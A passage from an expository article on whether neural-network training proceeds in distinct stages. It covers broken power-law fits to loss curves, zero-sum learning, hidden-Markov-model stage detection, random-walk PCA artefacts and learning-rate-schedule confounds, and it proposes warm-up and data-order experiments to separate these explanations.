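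A broken power law, whose exponent changes at some step, always fits at least as well as a single power law because it has more adjustable constants. If the break comes at step 10,000, data from earlier steps cannot reveal it, and judging from that data alone, the value at step 100,000 could be almost anything. A researcher therefore has to show that the fit improves enough to justify the extra constants and that a break found in one run predicts the curve of another.

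Training with several seeds helps with both questions. Fitting each run separately shows how much the exponent varies between runs. An error bar from a single curve can't show this, because neighbouring checkpoints are not independent. Averaging the runs before fitting can hide sudden jumps, because if each run jumps at a different step, the average rises gradually. PolyPythias has ten seeds per model size, which would allow separate fits for effective rank, though only in models with up to 410 million parameters.

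Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) give a good example of a demanding test in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, although it concerns the loss rather than representations. They fitted a formula to at most three training runs, then used it to predict whole loss curves for learning-rate schedules that were not in those runs. The predictions were accurate for several model sizes and architectures.

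### A break in the loss curve

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, report a break in the exponent that they call *loss deceleration*. They trained language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters for about 262,000 steps and also analysed the loss curves of two OLMo models. On a log-log plot, each curve resembles two straight lines. They describe it with

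L(t) = b · t^(−c₀) · (1 + (t/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Well before step d, the loss falls with exponent c₀, and well after it with exponent c₀ + c₁, where c₁ is negative. The constant f determines how gradual the change is. The last column of the table, calculated from their fitted values of f, gives the factor by which the step number grows while the exponent goes through the middle 80% of its change.

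| Model | Step of the break | Exponent before | Exponent after | Width of the change (factor in steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,900 | 0.17 | 0.013 | 2.4 |
| 144 million | 6,000 | 0.21 | 0.023 | 4.5 |
| 472 million | 4,600 | 0.23 | 0.035 | 5.6 |
| OLMo-1B | 3,700 | 0.27 | 0.034 | 28 |
| OLMo-7B | 4,600 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 28 |

The change is fairly sharp in the smallest model, but in OLMo-1B it lasts from about step 700 to step 20,000, which is hard to call abrupt.

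A loss curve can also bend as it approaches a floor that training cannot lower, but much too gradually to explain the break by itself. If the loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.27, the middle 80% of the change in slope would take more than a ten-million-fold increase in steps. The floor matters more for the exponent after the break, and Mircea and colleagues set it to zero to keep their fits stable. OLMo-7B ends with a loss of about 2.03. If the floor were 1.5, an exponent of 0.053 for the whole loss would correspond to about 0.2 for the part above the floor.

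The learning-rate warm-up cannot explain the break either. If the loss depended only on the summed learning rate, a linear warm-up would only double the exponent while it lasted, but the measured exponents drop by a factor of 5 to 13. In the models that Mircea and colleagues trained themselves, the learning rate was constant from step 2,000, well before the break.

So the loss of these models probably does not follow one power law, but a change of exponent is still a change of speed unless something else changes with it. Mircea and colleagues propose that the model enters a regime of *zero-sum learning*, in which an update that improves the predictions of some tokens worsens those of others. If Δℓᵢ is the change in the loss on token i, they measure the interference by

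D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

If the loss on one token falls by 1 and the loss on another rises by 0.9, D is about 0.95. The change in average loss equals the average size of the changes on individual tokens multiplied by 1 − D. Around the break, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which slowed the improvement tenfold, while the shrinking of the changes on individual tokens slowed it only 1.5-fold. Interference therefore accounts for most of the slowdown. The timing of the interference is less certain, because D depends on how many steps separate the two checkpoints compared. D rose sooner when Mircea and colleagues compared checkpoints 1,000 steps apart than when they compared each checkpoint with one at twice the step number.

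They also compared checkpoints at equal loss, so that the comparison did not depend on how fast each model learned. OLMo-1B checkpoints from after the break typically did better on downstream tasks than OLMo-7B checkpoints that had the same loss but came from before or during it. The two models were evidently not at the same point in a single course of development, even when their losses matched. But they also differ in size, and the smaller one had trained for longer when it reached the same loss. Comparing two runs of the same model would be more convincing.

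Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, moved the break. It came at step 5,650 with the usual AdamW and at step 1,569 with a newer optimiser called Muon, at a similar loss. The exponent after the break also differed, at 0.043 with AdamW and 0.011 with Muon. Speeding up training by a constant factor would have shifted the curve sideways on the log-log plot without changing its exponents. But training with Muon became unstable after the break, which may explain the lower exponent.

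### Hidden Markov models and change points

A *change-point* method searches for stages automatically. It tries splitting a curve at each possible step, fits a simple trend to each side, and picks the split with the smallest error. Because it tries many splits, it almost always finds one that fits better than a single trend. For the parabola y = x² between 0 and 1, two straight lines that meet in the middle have a mean squared error 16 times smaller than one line, even though the parabola has no break.

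Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, use hidden Markov models, which can combine many measurements. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the same network with many random seeds, 40 in most of their experiments.
2. Compute 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their average size and the spread of the singular values, and put them on a common scale.
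3. Fit a hidden Markov model with K states, each with its own typical values of the statistics.
4. Repeat the fit for different K and choose the one with the lowest *Bayesian information criterion* on runs left out of the fit. This criterion rewards a good fit and penalises extra constants.

The result is a map of states and transitions. The map for a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 has forks. The fastest runs went directly from the first state to the one in which they generalised, while slower runs passed through one or two others first. A difference in speed alone would change only how long a run stays in each state, so the forks suggest that the runs took different paths.

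For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, all 40 runs passed through the same sequence of states. Hu and colleagues describe this training as smooth and the transitions as similar to one another, with the overall size of the weights increasing at each one. The method still divided training into states because it can represent a steady change only as a series of flat steps. If a statistic rises evenly from 0 to 1, fitting it with one step gives a mean squared error of 0.083, five steps give 0.0033, and ten give 0.0008. Adding states keeps improving the fit until the error is small compared with the noise. The information criterion only compares models with different numbers of steps, so it does not test whether a steady change would fit better.

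van der Wal and colleagues applied the method to their Pythia runs with five states. For the 14-million-parameter models, the transitions came on average at steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000. Cutting the run after the first transition into four equal parts would put the other three at 39,500, 74,000 and 108,500. (This comparison is not from the paper.) The near match is what one would expect from a steady drift. The boundaries varied little between seeds, but they would also vary little if every run drifted at the same rate. The 160-million-parameter models give a less even division, with transitions at steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000.

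The points where runs diverge are again more informative than the boundaries between states. Eight of the ten runs with 410 million parameters passed through the states in order. The other two, which both had sudden spikes in their loss, entered one state early, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier one. They diverged from the other eight well before their accuracy fell behind, so the map showed a real difference in the weights before the benchmarks did.

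### A null model without stages

A researcher can test whether detected stages are meaningful by applying the same method to artificial runs that have no stages. A suitable *null model* matches the real runs in starting and final values, noise and checkpoint spacing, but changes gradually throughout. If the method also finds five states in these artificial runs, finding five in the real ones is no evidence of stages. A clearly better fit or sharper transitions than the artificial runs ever produce would be evidence. Hu and colleagues suggest a more flexible model that allows both discrete states and continuous change. In such a model, a boundary between states could mark a change in the direction of drift instead of a sudden jump.

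Even a reversal needs to be compared with a null model, because a random walk can produce one. Researchers often reduce a training run to a few principal components and look for turning points in the resulting path. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives the path this procedure gives for a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. After t of n steps, the position along the k-th component is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The first component therefore moves in one direction throughout, while the second falls until the middle of the run and then rises. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola with one clear turning point. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula.

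The formula puts the second component's turning point at step 500 in a random walk of 1,000 steps, but at step 1,000 if the walk continues to step 2,000. So if a turning point moves when the researcher adds later checkpoints, it is probably an artefact.

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post accompanying Hoogland and colleagues' work, acknowledges this problem in its own principal component analysis of a model's outputs during training. It accepts only turning points that occur at the same time and place in several projections. Two points in the small language model passed this test. One corresponded to learning that a new word starts with a space, and the other to learning to continue repeated patterns. Consistency between projections is a useful filter, but the link to interpretable behaviour is better evidence, because a random walk has no such link.

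### Learning-rate schedules

Almost every large training run changes its learning rate along the way, so a boundary in a complexity curve may come from the schedule. One remedy is to use the learning rate summed over all steps as the clock. Luo and colleagues found that runs with the same sum end with similar losses, but that a gap remains. Their formula for the loss is

L(t) = L₀ + A · S(t)^(−α) − LD(t)

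where S is the summed learning rate and LD is an additional drop that occurs when the learning rate decreases. Suppose the learning rate is cut tenfold at step 8,000. From then on, S grows ten times more slowly, so the first two terms predict that the loss curve flattens. In fact the loss drops further, because a high learning rate makes the weights overshoot and oscillate, and a lower one lets them settle. The cut thus produces something that looks like a new stage of rapid learning, and the summed learning rate does not remove it. Nobody has established which clock, if any, would do the same job for effective rank or intrinsic dimension.

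*Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training* (Ding, 2026) shows how a schedule can disturb an otherwise regular relation. Ding continued training the 70-million-parameter Pythia model on texts scrambled to different degrees. At each recorded step, Ding fitted the growth in the typical size of the weights to a measure of how well each token in the text predicts the next. R² was between 0.91 and 0.99 for most of the 8,000 steps, but it dropped to about 0.52 around step 250, just after a 200-step warm-up.

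Ding attributes this dip in R² to the learning rate, which had just risen steeply while the text had hardly begun to affect the weights. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Ding did not vary the warm-up. R² is also low whenever the text accounts for little variation. For the same amount of noise, R² is 0.5 if the text accounts for as much variation as the noise does, and 0.95 if it accounts for 20 times as much. The R² curve alone therefore can't establish that the dip is a boundary between two kinds of learning. The fit compares different texts at one step and is not a power law in training time.

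The representations also seem to follow the learning rate schedule. van der Wal and colleagues trained linear probes for seven linguistic tasks at successive checkpoints and measured the angle between the directions of probes from neighbouring checkpoints. The angle grew until about step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000 and then shrank, roughly in line with the learning rate. The spacing of the checkpoints could add to this pattern, because the gap between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints widens until step 1,000 and is constant afterwards. Even a network that changed at a steady rate would show a growing angle at first.

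Repeating a run with new seeds does not remove this confound. All fifty PolyPythias runs use the same schedule and text collection, but differ in their initial weights and in how the text is arranged into batches. Their agreement is good evidence that the timing does not depend on one particular data order, but the runs would also agree if the warm-up determined the timing.

### Interventions that could decide the question

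The most direct test of a schedule effect is to train the same model with warm-ups of different lengths. Suppose a boundary appears at step 2,000, when a 2,000-step warm-up ends. The table gives the step at which the boundary should appear with two other warm-up lengths under three explanations, assuming a linear warm-up to the same maximum learning rate.

| Length of warm-up | The end of the warm-up causes the boundary | The boundary comes at a fixed summed learning rate | The boundary comes after a fixed amount of data |
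|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

The three explanations can't be distinguished using only the original warm-up, as with the published Pythia checkpoints, where the initial collapse of effective rank happens during the warm-up. The models studied by Mircea and colleagues happened to have different warm-ups, with 5,000 steps for OLMo-7B and 2,000 for the others. The break came later in OLMo-7B than in OLMo-1B, although among the researchers' own models, larger ones tended to break earlier. They think the longer warm-up is probably the reason, but the two OLMo models also differ in other ways.

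Changing the order of the data tests whether the network has to learn things in a particular sequence. If a model learns short phrases before longer dependencies even when the training text presents the difficult material first, the order probably comes from the network or the task. If the order of learning follows the data, the stages come from the curriculum. Elgaar and Amiri found that different data orders mainly changed how long training spent in each state of a hidden Markov model, but these states may not reveal a change in which skills the network learns first.

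A third kind of experiment blocks the mechanism that supposedly produces a stage. Hu and colleagues did something similar with the forks in their maps. When they added layer normalisation to the transformer that learned modular addition and reduced the batch size, it converged about 30 times faster and the forks disappeared. Conversely, a fork appeared when they removed batch normalisation and skip connections from the ResNet. Runs that took the faster branch converged after about 3,500 steps on average, and those that took the slower one after about 7,300.

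The transformer could learn modular addition without the slow detour, so the detour was not a necessary stage. But memorisation and generalisation still fell in different states after the change that removed it. Hu and colleagues changed two things at once in the transformer, and two in the ResNet, so it is unclear which change mattered in either network.

Zero-sum learning has not yet been tested this way. Mircea and colleagues suggest reducing the conflict between tokens directly, and methods for training one network on several tasks already adjust conflicting gradients. If such a method removed the break without otherwise changing the early part of the curve, the conflict would be the cause of the break. If the break stayed where it was, the conflict would more likely be a by-product of the slowdown. Measuring effective rank in the same runs would also show whether the representations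 start to change in a different way at the break or only change more slowly.
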